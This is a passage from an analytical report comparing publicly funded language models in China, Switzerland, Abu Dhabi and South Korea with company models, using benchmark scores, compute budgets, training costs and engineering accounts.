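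PanGu can be compared more directly with a company model. In July 2021 Baidu published ERNIE 3.0, with 10 billion parameters, and reported that it beat the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α on most Chinese tasks when neither model was given examples. Baidu chose the tasks, and the comparison didn't include the largest PanGu.

MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* says the laboratory's supercomputer, Cloud Brain, helped both Huawei and Baidu train language models, and that the laboratory now uses it to run models such as DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. Peng Cheng thus showed early that Ascend chips could train a large model, but DeepSeek still had trouble with them four years later.

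BAAI stopped competing to build the largest models and in 2023 released Wu Dao 3.0, a family of much smaller models that startups could run on modest hardware. Dilmegani's *Wu Dao 3.0* gives limited access to advanced chips as one of the reasons. The family's Aquila language models had 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, while researchers at Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu had trained one with 130 billion the year before.

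### Shanghai AI Laboratory builds on company models

Shanghai AI Laboratory has stayed closest to the leading companies. In June 2023 it presented InternLM, a model with 104 billion parameters trained from scratch with the company SenseTime. InternLM scored 62.7 on C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, against 71.1 for Zhipu's ChatGLM2 the same month. In January 2025 the laboratory reported that InternLM3, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, did slightly better on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of similar size, which was trained on 18 trillion. InternLM3's score of 57.6 was still well below the 75.9 of DeepSeek's V3, released a few weeks earlier.

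The laboratory then stopped pretraining its main models from scratch. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a 241-billion-parameter model for scientific work, whose language component is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The laboratory added a vision encoder and a component for measurements over time, and trained the model on a further 5 trillion tokens of text, more than half of it scientific. Only about 2% of ordinary web data belonged to the fields the laboratory wanted, so it filtered the data to raise that share to over 50%.

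Starting from Alibaba's Qwen3 saved the state laboratory roughly $8 million in pretraining compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba had trained Qwen3, which has 22 billion active parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The state laboratory's additional pretraining, with 28 billion active parameters and 5 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, that is about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The laboratory therefore paid for roughly 15% of the pretraining compute behind its own model, and for none of the research behind Qwen3.

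Its next model, Intern-S1-Pro, has a trillion parameters and was expanded from Intern-S1, which was itself built on Qwen3. To enlarge the model, the laboratory sorted the experts into eight groups and gave each group copies of the experts Intern-S1 had used most. The new model uses one expert from each group for every token, and each group sits on its own chip, so all the chips get the same amount of work. In a trial with a 30-billion-parameter model, distributing the strong and weak experts differently lowered performance by more than 20 points. The laboratory reports that quadrupling the model's size reduced training efficiency by only about 20%.

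The table compares three generations of these models with strong Chinese company models of the time. The company scores for 2025 are Alibaba's own, and the others come from the laboratory's tests in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). The last row uses a different mathematics test.

| Date | Shanghai model | Company model | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
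| July 2025 | Intern-S1 | Alibaba's Qwen3 (July version) | 83.5 against 84.4 | 86.0 against 92.3 |
| Early 2026 | Intern-S1-Pro | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 86.6 against 87.1 | 93.1 against 96.1 |
| July 2026 | Intern-S2-Preview | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 89.8 against 87.2 | 91.6 against 92.5 |

On tests like these, the laboratory is close behind the companies and sometimes ahead. The gap was larger in programming, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 74.3 on a set of recent coding problems and Kimi K2.5 scored 85.0.

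The laboratory's large apparent lead in science may partly reflect its choice of training data and tests. Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5 on Biology-Instructions, a test of reading DNA, RNA and protein sequences, while Kimi K2.5 scored 10.7. The laboratory had trained its model on the dataset that accompanies this test, and there is no sign that Moonshot did the same. The result shows that a general model can learn these tasks well if someone prepares the data, but it is much weaker evidence of how Kimi would do after the same training. Two of the science tests on which Intern-S2-Preview did best are also the laboratory's own.

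### The 2026 releases

The largest Intern-S2-Preview model, with 397 billion parameters, was released on 17 July 2026 (网易's *397B参数追平万亿模型，上海AI Lab发布科学智能体新基座* (2026)). Its technical report doesn't name the model it started from, but it was very likely Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 also has a 397-billion-parameter version, and the laboratory made a smaller model in the series by continuing to train Qwen3.5, according to that model's download page (InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*).

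If so, the difference between the two large models is roughly what the laboratory's own training added. The score rose from 43.6 to 61.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of long software engineering tasks, and from 51.3 to 67.4 on Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a command line. Post-training probably accounts for most of these large gains.

The laboratory also made the whole training process 1.7 times faster, which cuts its cost by about 40% at a fixed chip price. Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating practice answers one token at a time. The laboratory had a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once, and kept retraining the small model to match the large one as it changed. The technique existed before, but making it work at this scale takes capable engineers, which the laboratory clearly has.

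In September the Shanghai laboratory released the full Intern-S2 and a second model, Atria Dawn Preview, which it built on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Atria came first on five of 16 benchmarks and second on three, according to *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (赵, 2026), which covers six models that had just joined China's national supercomputing platform. Other developers also used companies' models. Zidong Taichu, a model series that began at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used a small Qwen model, and a team started by the Shanghai Innovation Institute used DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

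In October, Intern-S2 helped prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a major open problem about dynamical systems, and the proof passed formal verification (雷峰网's *上海AI实验室“书生-S2”大模型进入前沿数学研究流程*). The laboratory's latest release, Sage S2.1 Flash, combines scientific perception with general agent skills. It achieved the best results on four agent benchmarks, according to 网易's *上海AI Lab开源Sage S2.1 Flash技术报告* (20 November 2026).

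### From Wu Dao to Zhipu and Moonshot

Jie Tang, a computer science professor at Tsinghua and a vice director of BAAI, led the development of Wu Dao (Tsinghua University). He also cofounded Zhipu, now Z.ai, which grew out of his research group in 2019. The company's GLM models are named after a training method that researchers from Tsinghua and BAAI published in 2021. Yang Zhilin, a former student of Tang's who also worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and its Kimi models now compete with Zhipu's. Liu Zhiyuan, another Tsinghua researcher who worked on Wu Dao, cofounded ModelBest, which specializes in small models.

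Zhipu is older than Wu Dao, and Tang also had ties to other companies, so BAAI did not simply train people whom companies then took away. In its references, *PanGu-α* (2021) lists Tang as a co-author of the paper on Alibaba's M6, which means he contributed to the largest models of both the institute and its main corporate rival. People have also moved from companies to state institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory's first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded SenseTime, and its current one, Zhou Bowen, had led AI research at the online retailer JD.com and started his own company.

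BAAI probably mattered most for its timing. It let a hundred scientists learn how to train a very large language model in 2020 and 2021, when few Chinese investors would have paid for that work. Beijing's city government put 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) into the academy in 2018 and 2019, according to VentureBeat. If that money helped Zhipu and Moonshot start even a year earlier, it may have been very well spent. But Tang already had a research group and Yang had already coauthored XLNet, a well-known language model, so both might have founded their companies without BAAI.

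The institutes' software and data have also been useful to others. Developers around the world use BAAI's published models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. Shanghai AI Laboratory offers tools for training, running and testing language models, and a program called MinerU that extracts text, tables and equations from PDF files. Companies have less reason to maintain such tools for everyone, although many Chinese companies give away their models.

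A government deciding whether to fund AI research at all should count the people and tools the institutes have produced, and by that standard BAAI in particular looks good. If it wants to build frontier models itself, it should judge the institutes by their models, which have fallen behind. In 2021, BAAI and Peng Cheng were training some of the largest models in China. Five years later, the strongest state institute was adapting models from Alibaba and Zhipu. In mid-2026, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, a company BAAI's former project leader had helped build, led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index with 51 points, seven more than DeepSeek's V4-Pro (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*).

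### Why the companies pulled ahead

Salaries may be only part of the explanation. Peng Cheng is what Chinese officials call a new type of research and development institution, which gives it more freedom in hiring and pay than an ordinary public body has. But a public institute can't easily offer ownership. Zhipu's early employees could hold shares in a company that went public in January 2026, and a researcher with a promising idea could raise money and run a company around it, as Yang did.

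Money for computing probably mattered more. BAAI received an average of about $27 million a year in 2018 and 2019. Zhipu later spent about $216 million on research computing in one year, eight times as much. BAAI's budget may have grown by then, but the cost of staying near the frontier rose very quickly, and a startup could raise hundreds of millions of dollars at once. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) mentions a $400 million deal for Zhipu backed by the venture capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

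The regional system also divided public money among four institutes in four cities. Each needed chips, engineers and data, and none had the budget of a large company. In a separate analysis, MERICS describes Peng Cheng as part of a national effort to pool scarce computing for model training, and warns that the money could be wasted without coordination.

Access to Nvidia chips does not fully explain the difference between the institutes and the companies. Peng Cheng and Huawei trained PanGu-α on Ascend chips in 2021 to show that domestic hardware could do the job, more than a year before the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Shanghai AI Laboratory evidently had modern Nvidia chips in 2025, because the training software it describes for Intern-S1 uses features of the H100 generation. The US Commerce Department has put Peng Cheng on its Entity List, which restricts American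 exports, but it added Zhipu in January 2025, and Zhipu still built GLM-5.2. GMT8 Press reports that Zhipu runs the model for customers on several kinds of Chinese chips, though that is easier than training on them. The institutes and companies may still have had very different numbers of chips.

The scores give some support to the idea that companies learn from their customers. Intern-S2-Preview beat GLM-5.2 on the knowledge test but lost on all eight tests in which a model had to act as an agent. The gap was tiny on SWE-Bench Pro (61.6 against 62.1) but large on Terminal-Bench (67.4 against 77.9) and on WildClawBench, a collection of long tasks with real software tools (44.7 against 54.2). Zhipu sells a coding assistant and can see where it fails. The laboratory relied heavily on public collections for its coding training tasks, about 215,000 in all, and wrote software to generate more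 general ones.

However, GLM-5.2 is also almost twice as large, with 744 billion parameters, which could account for part of the gap. Atria offers a partial check because the laboratory built it by training GLM-5.2 further. It took first place on five of 16 tests of research, engineering and office work. Zhipu had already polished GLM-5.2 as an agent model, so this result suggests that the laboratory's lack of customers is not a severe handicap. The laboratory seems to be good at improving models but short of what it needs to create the largest ones.

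Some of the institutes also had different goals from the start, so it would be unfair to fault Zhejiang Lab for losing to GLM-5.2 at programming. This defense is weaker for BAAI, which presented Wu Dao 2.0 as a rival to Google's and OpenAI's best models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's focus on science may be as much a sensible response to the companies' lead as a reason for it.

### Public money on both sides

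The comparison cannot isolate the effect of state funding, because the companies receive state money too. ITIF notes that the Chinese government fills gaps in private funding, especially in regions that private investors overlook. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* traces the same strategy back to solar panels and electric cars. In March 2025 alone, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, more than five times what BAAI received from Beijing in 2018 and 2019. BAAI and Zhipu therefore differ more in who made the decisions and who stood to profit than in whether the state paid.

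The comparison also cannot separate the quality of the institutes from the effect of the people who left. Researchers who wanted to build the best general model had good reasons to start or join a company once investors were willing to pay for one. Their departure strengthened the companies and weakened the institutes. If Tang and Yang had stayed at BAAI with the money their companies later raised, the academy might have built something like GLM-5.2, or its managers might have spent the money on setting another record for model size.

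## Apertus and Falcon: two publicly funded models set beside Meta's

Shanghai AI Laboratory avoided most of the cost of pretraining by starting from company models, but Switzerland and Abu Dhabi paid to train large models from scratch. Each can be compared with a Meta model from about the same time. The Swiss model Apertus-70B (2025) is about the same size as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and was trained on about as much text, so the comparison shows how much capability each developer got from similar compute. Abu Dhabi's Falcon-180B (2023) took about 4.5 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, so comparing them can show what Abu Dhabi gained from the extra compute.

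### The same compute, different scores

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which operates the public supercomputer Alps. All 17 members of the core team worked at the two universities. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) puts pretraining at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. The table uses the simpler formula for both models, which gives a slightly lower figure. Meta's chip-hours come from its model card, and the scores come from tests the Swiss team ran on both models before post-training.

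| | Apertus-70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | about 6 million | 7.0 million |
| Utilization | about 30% | about 25% |
| Language understanding (average of six tests) | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Factual knowledge (average of seven tests) | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 65.2 | 75.9 |
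| The same subjects in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 58.2 | 69.8 |
| Commonsense reasoning in many languages (XCOPA) | 69.8 | 66.7 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 60.2 | 68.6 |

Alps uses Nvidia GH200 chips, which have the same peak 16-bit speed as Meta's H100s. The 6 million chip-hours exclude failures, downtime and a slow start. The Swiss team estimates that repeating the run would realistically take 4,096 chips about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which would lower utilization to about 20%. Meta's total probably includes some such overhead, so the two developers seem to have used their chips about equally well.

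Apertus gained less knowledge than Llama from the same number of operations. It roughly matched Llama on language understanding but scored more than ten points lower on MMLU. Llama did better even on the questions about Switzerland, which the Swiss team behind Apertus had written.

The smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus averaged 56.9 on the factual tests, compared with 53.2 for Meta's Llama of the same size. Moving up to 70 billion parameters, which took roughly nine times the compute, raised Llama's average by 13.5 points but Apertus's by only 2. Both Apertus models learned from nearly the same data under the same rules, so those rules can't be the main reason the larger one fell behind.

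Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the parameters. Developers lower it near the end of training, which usually improves a model noticeably. The smaller Apertus improved as expected, but the larger one barely improved. The larger model's highest learning rate was 0.00001, one-eleventh of the smaller model's. Meta used 0.00015 for its 70-billion-parameter model, but the two developers' rates are not directly comparable because they used different update methods. The Swiss team had a tight schedule and could not test more values at full scale.

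The team changed the network's activation function and used AdEMAMix, an update method that gives more weight to older corrections. In smaller experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model with these and other changes matched a standard Llama design with 30% to 40% fewer training tokens. In a repeat of the early training of OLMo 2, an open American model, the Swiss recipe needed 30% fewer tokens at 7 billion parameters. If the learning rate was indeed too low, the large run lost much of that advantage.

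### Post-training widened the gap

The finished chat models differ more. The Swiss team compared Apertus with Llama 3.3 70B, a later Meta model of the same size, and with K2-Chat, from Abu Dhabi's AI university. K2-Chat has 65 billion parameters and its base model was trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about a twelfth as many operations as Apertus's.

| Test | Apertus-70B | K2-Chat | Llama 3.3 70B |
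|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.6 | 65.7 | 87.5 |
| Global-MMLU | 62.7 | 49.8 | 77.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 87.7 | 95.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 84.8 | 94.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 40.7 | 60.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 48.4 | 90.8 |

K2-Chat beat Apertus in programming and mathematics despite having a much smaller pretraining budget. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which the team had not yet used on Apertus. They had trained Apertus on example conversations and then on preferences between answers, which suited a public chatbot but did little for mathematics. Part of the preference training used a charter of Swiss values that 97% of survey respondents with an opinion agreed with.

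The mix of pretraining text probably mattered too. Meta reported that 17% of Llama 3's text was code and 25% concerned mathematics and reasoning. In the first third of Apertus's training, code made up under 3% of the available text and mathematics under 1%. Code rose to about 8% in the final stage. Meta classified its text differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Meta also used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve its smaller Llama models during post-training, and the chat model's 7.0 million chip-hours don't cover that help. A public team that trains only one large model has no stronger model of its own to use this way.

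### Training on a machine built for science

Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips and serves climate researchers, physicists and many others. CSCS can use software to divide it into separate clusters, and the one for AI had about 1,500 nodes with four chips each. Pretraining ran from March to early August 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what the engineers had to repair.

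Storage caused much of the early trouble. The training text filled 63 terabytes, and thousands of processes read it at once from a file system shared with other scientists, so training slowed when an unrelated job read or wrote a lot of data. The engineers moved the text to solid-state drives, which handle many small reads well, and sent the saved copies of the model to ordinary hard disks, which are good enough for long continuous writes. They also spread the 20-gigabyte software package that every node loads at the start across several storage devices. Some of the problems returned with the 8-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model processes text faster and so reads more of it per second.

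The network needed repairs at several levels. Nvidia's communication software doesn't work directly with the HPE network in Alps, so it relies on a plug-in and a library called libfabric. Mismatched versions of the two made communication unstable. Libfabric also sent certain control messages as ordinary traffic, and they got stuck whenever the network was busy. CSCS and its suppliers fixed this in libfabric itself, so other centers benefit too. The training program also exchanged many small messages, each with a fixed delay, so the team combined them into fewer large ones.

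Other faults came from the chips' drivers and the operating system. One driver feature moved data between the two types of memory in a GH200 and interrupted some processor cores so often that speeds became unpredictable. The operating system sometimes stored copies of files in the memory that training needed, so CSCS began checking that at least 90% of a chip's memory was free before a job could use it. A timing error in the Linux kernel frequently crashed nodes. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel approved for Alps in 2025 still contained it, so the engineers had to write a workaround.

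In early runs on 2,048 chips, throughput varied widely and jobs restarted often. After the repairs, throughput was almost constant, apart from short dips when the software saved the model or cleaned up memory. On 4,096 chips, each chip processed 723 tokens per second, about 80% of its speed in a 32-chip test. At that pace, 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days without interruption, so the team's realistic estimate of 90 days leaves a third of the time for failures and other overhead.

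Only some of these problems came from using a scientific computer. A company with a cluster used only for AI would not have had climate models competing for its storage, and it could have updated its kernel without first checking that every other user's programs still worked. It would still have run into the driver faults and a defect in Nvidia's compiler that made large jobs almost certain to crash at startup.

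Sharing Alps with other users also affected the schedule. At times, other high-priority work took up most of the machine, including entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for large scientific computations. A storm also interrupted the cooling system, which uses lake water. When the team checked which websites allowed AI training, its requests looked like a cyberattack to internet providers. If the providers had blocked the center's addresses, other scientists would have lost access to outside services. But CSCS also lent the team nodes from other clusters to help Apertus meet its release deadline.

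Apertus went much better than Argonne's AuroraGPT. The Swiss team used Nvidia chips, which already had mature training software. It also had a deadline and the use of a large part of a shared machine for several months. The 70-billion-parameter run produced only one invalid loss value, which the team attributes to a hardware fault. A publicly funded team on a shared machine can evidently finish a long training run if it gets enough priority.

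### The price of opt-outs, languages and openness

Apertus had goals that Llama didn't have, and a fair comparison has to account for their effect. The team used only openly available text and respected robots.txt, the file in which website owners can tell crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, but the Swiss team applied the files as they stood in January 2025 to pages collected since 2013. If a site blocked even one of the AI crawlers on the team's list, the team removed all of that site's text.

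The filter covered up to two million of the largest sites and removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. The main multilingual collection shrank from 47 trillion to 45 trillion tokens, but Apertus needed only 15 trillion in all, so the team didn't have to shorten the training run. It may still have lost unusually good text, since publishers have more reason than most site owners to block crawlers. In a related study, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that respecting opt-outs caused almost no loss of general knowledge, but did cause a loss in specialized fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing.

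To keep the model from reproducing its training text word for word, the team did not train it to predict about 2% of the tokens. This used at most 2% of the run's chip-hours. In the team's experiments the method did no clear harm, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on most tests than one trained normally. Apertus did not reproduce the test passages the team had planted in its data, even those repeated 128 times. The exceptions were famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which appear online in many slightly different versions.

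Languages took up far more of the budget. About 40% of the training text, or 6 trillion tokens, was not in English, and it covered 1,811 languages. Even if none of this text helped on English tests, Apertus would have had 60% of Llama's useful compute, a disadvantage equal to about three and a half months of normal progress in methods. That is too small to explain why Apertus, released fourteen months after Llama 3.1, still scored ten points lower on MMLU. In return, Apertus translated between German and all six written forms of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, better than Llama 3.3 did.

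Publishing the data recipes, code and intermediate versions took staff time but hardly any computing, and other developers can now reuse the work. Meta released only the finished weights, under a license with restrictions. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can stop releasing models or tighten its terms at any time. A government that worries about this might pay for a weaker model it can rebuild itself, but it should know how much weaker that model is. The smaller Apertus followed the same rules and still beat Meta's on factual knowledge, which suggests that the rules account for only a small part of the gap.

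### What Apertus would have cost on the market

At $2 per chip-hour, the main run of Apertus-70B would have cost about $12 million, or nearly $18 million with the realistic overhead. At prices between $1.50 and $3, the estimate ranges from $9 million to $27 million. Llama 3.1 70B would have cost $14 million at $2. These figures cover only the final runs.

The Swiss researchers received the computing as a grant from CSCS, so they did not pay that bill. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the chips used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $750,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A ministry that counted only the electricity would understate the cost of Apertus by a factor of more than fifteen. The realistic 8.8 million chip-hours are about 9% of what all the GH200 chips in Alps can provide in a year, and other researchers could not use them.

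DeepSeek's V3 is a harder standard to meet than Llama. It came out nine months before Apertus, and its pretraining took half as many operations and fewer than half as many chip-hours. DeepSeek reported a score of 88.5% on MMLU for the finished model, compared with 69.6% for the finished Apertus model. The Swiss team considered a mixture of experts, the main source of V3's savings, but hadn't tested the design enough to risk using it. The team did try 8-bit arithmetic on the smaller model, which made training 26% faster, but went back to 16 bits when the model's predictions became clearly worse after 300 billion tokens.

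### Apertus after its first year

The team has since worked on several of these weaknesses. The Swiss AI Initiative, the program behind Apertus, says it released 16 small models in June 2026 to demonstrate ways of making models cheaper to run. Apertus 1.5 followed in July, according to *PHOENIQS macht Apertus 1.5 verfügbar* (2026), a press release from a company that offers the model. The Swiss AI Initiative says the new version can reason, handles longer texts, accepts other input besides text, and follows instructions better.

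Large-scale reinforcement learning brought new engineering problems because many copies of the model must run at once. In one program, two copies on the same node sometimes picked the same network port and crashed. Coles and colleagues put the chance of this at 0.6% in a small job and 78% on 256 nodes. Building a software package to test one fix could take ten hours. Commercial labs have been working on such problems for longer.

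Public developers also lack feedback from users. Tan and colleagues argue that companies gain a growing advantage because they learn from how people use their products and rarely share that data. The Apertus team partly addressed this in September 2026 by agreeing with the Swiss software company Proton that users of Proton's AI assistant Lumo could volunteer feedback for improving Apertus (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)).

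Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that the canton of Ticino has a version of Apertus for its own translations, and that people had downloaded the models more than four million times by September 2026. She also found that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its ability to compete. Apertus's Romansh has improved further, and the language's umbrella organization says the organization's own translation system contributed (*Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische*). Large companies have little commercial reason to make similar improvements for a language with so few speakers.

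### Falcon-180B and Llama 2 70B

Abu Dhabi instead trained a bigger model. Its Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research center funded by the emirate's government, released Falcon-180B in September 2023, seven weeks after Meta released Llama 2. TII rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips from Amazon's cloud, so it didn't have to design, buy or install a machine. The chip-hours in the table come from Hugging Face, which hosted Falcon-180B, and from Meta's report.

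| | Falcon-180B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 3.5 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| A100 chip-hours | about 7 million | 1.72 million |
| Utilization | about 48% | about 43% |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $14 million | $3.4 million |
| Hugging Face ranking, September 2023 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| MMLU, same ranking | 70.5 | 69.8 |

TII's engineers used their chips slightly more efficiently than Meta's, even though the rented chips had slower connections than a dedicated cluster would have. The inefficiency came from the model itself. Falcon used 4.5 times as much compute as Llama 2 but led it by little more than one point in Hugging Face's ranking of open models. That lead disappeared two months later when Hugging Face added two tests, including one of school mathematics, on which Falcon solved about 46% of the problems and Llama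 2 about 54%. TII reported better results on its own selection of tests and placed Falcon close to Google's PaLM 2 Large.

If Falcon and Llama 2 were about equally capable, TII's methods were about ten months behind Meta's at the usual rate of progress. Falcon's training data, which was about 85% filtered web text and only about 3% code, may explain part of the gap. Customers would also have had to pay for more chips to get similar answers from Falcon, because its parameters fill 360 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, compared with 140 for Llama 2.

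### Abu Dhabi's smaller Falcons and the K2 models

TII did not build a larger successor. Falcon 2, in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon 3 model, that December, had 10 billion. The Falcon-H1 series of May 2025 went up to 34 billion. It replaced part of the usual attention mechanism with layers that keep a running summary of the text, so processing long documents takes less computation. In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

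Later Falcon models were smaller, but some took about as much compute to train. The 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the same number as Falcon-180B. TII said the model could compete with Llama 3.3 70B, and its parameters take up less than a fifth of the memory that Falcon-180B's do. TII had used about the same compute to produce a much better model that far more people could afford to run.

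Abu Dhabi also pays for a second effort, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The first, released in May 2024, was the 65-billion-parameter base model of K2-Chat. Its developers reported that it beat Llama 2 70B with 35% less compute. This was a modest saving, because Llama 2 was ten months old by then, and average progress over that time would have cut the compute needed by more than three quarters.

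In September 2025 the university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, much as Shanghai AI Laboratory builds on Qwen3. That December it went back to training from scratch with K2-V2, which became the base for a second K2 Think in January 2026. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, a fifth fewer than Apertus. Its developers published the data and code and reported that it beat Qwen2.5-72B, which had outscored Apertus on most of the Swiss team's tests. A fully open public model can therefore do considerably better than Apertus with less pretraining compute, although K2-V2 did not have to cover Apertus's 1,811 languages.

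Tan and colleagues argue that Europe divided its public computing among so many national language models that no project had enough for a frontier model. Abu Dhabi has fewer teams and more money, but even there, two institutions are training general models from scratch.

### Distance from the frontier

Falcon-180B and the first Apertus both answered about 70% of MMLU questions correctly, the score OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 86.4% in March 2023, and Llama 3.3 70B got 87.5% in the Apertus team's tests. The teams asked the questions in different ways, so the scores are only roughly comparable. On this measure, Llama 3.3 was 21 months behind the frontier when Meta released it in December 2024, and Apertus was about three years behind at its release in September 2025.

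By December 2026 all of them are about four years behind, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared within months of each other. MMLU no longer separates the best models, but GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, still shows the gap. Guessing gives 25% on GPQA, where Apertus scored 30.6% and Llama 3.3 scored 59.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on questions of this kind in CAISI's evaluation. Apertus 1.5 and the newer K2 models are probably closer, because their developers have worked most on reasoning.

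Closing the gap would take more computing, which Alps could supply only by giving up its other work. At the speed the Apertus team reached, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all 10,752 of Alps's GH200 chips for more than eleven months. Most Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

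## South Korea: the state pays and companies compete

In June 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a project to develop an independent Korean foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. The ministry had companies compete for state support and left the researchers in those companies, whereas public institutes employed the researchers who built Apertus and Falcon. The target is at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

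In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams from 15 applicants. The lead companies were LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the search company Naver's cloud division, the games-company offshoot NC AI, and the startup Upstage. Each team included universities and smaller companies as partners.

The most valuable support was computing power. The ministry rented Nvidia chips from two of the five teams, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which at first trained on their own chips, and lent the rented ones to the other three. It also bought training data for the teams to share and offered to help pay for researchers hired from abroad. The ministry planned to review the teams about every six months, eliminating one each time and freeing chips for the others, until two remained.

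All five teams presented a model on 30 December 2025, less than five months after the selection. Even Lux, the quickest of the US Department of Energy's recent purchases, took more than twice as long just to start running. The Korean ministry did not have to build a machine or recruit researchers, because the companies already had both.

### The dispute over foreign components

The ministry required teams to train their models from scratch so that Korea could keep improving them without foreign help, but it had not made clear how this rule applied to a model with several parts. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one of Zhipu's. He had compared the parameters that rescale the signals between layers and found the two models' values almost proportional. But these parameters typically start at 1.0 and stay fairly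 close to one another, so unrelated models also look alike on this measure. Upstage publicly showed its training records the next day, and Ko later apologized.

The complaint against Naver Cloud was correct. Its model processed images with an encoder whose trained parameters came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Naver said the encoder was a standard component and that the company had developed the core of the model itself.

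At the first review, in mid-January, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessments for 35 and user assessments for 25. LG came first in all three categories, and NC AI was eliminated on its total score. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to stay, but the ministry disqualified it because of the encoder. The ministry explained that teams could use published designs but had to train the parameters themselves from scratch. SK Telecom therefore stayed in the competition despite a complaint that its design resembled DeepSeek's.

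This rule is easy to check against training records and has a sensible purpose, because a team that can't train a component will struggle to improve it. But the contest lost Naver, one of Korea's most experienced developers, over an encoder that was a small part of its model and mattered little to the model's cost. Naver could probably have trained a replacement if it had known how strictly the ministry would apply the rule.

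The ministry then changed its rules to admit another team. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to reapply, and the startup Motif Technologies got the place in February.

### The second review

In August the ministry eliminated Motif, whose Motif 3 scored highest of the four models on the Artificial Analysis index. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world, ahead of every other model from outside the US and China. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (서, 2026) gives the detailed results.

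| Assessment | Maximum points | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Tests by a Korean government agency | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

The ministry divided index scores by about four to get points, so full marks required a score of about 100, and even the best models score far below that. This reduced Motif's lead over LG from 16 index points to four points in the evaluation. If the ministry had given full marks for 51, the score of the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the lead would have been almost eight points. The teams scored almost the same on the government agency's tests, so the result depended heavily on the opinions of experts and users. It isn't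 clear whether another formula would have saved Motif, because the ministry has not published the teams' total scores.

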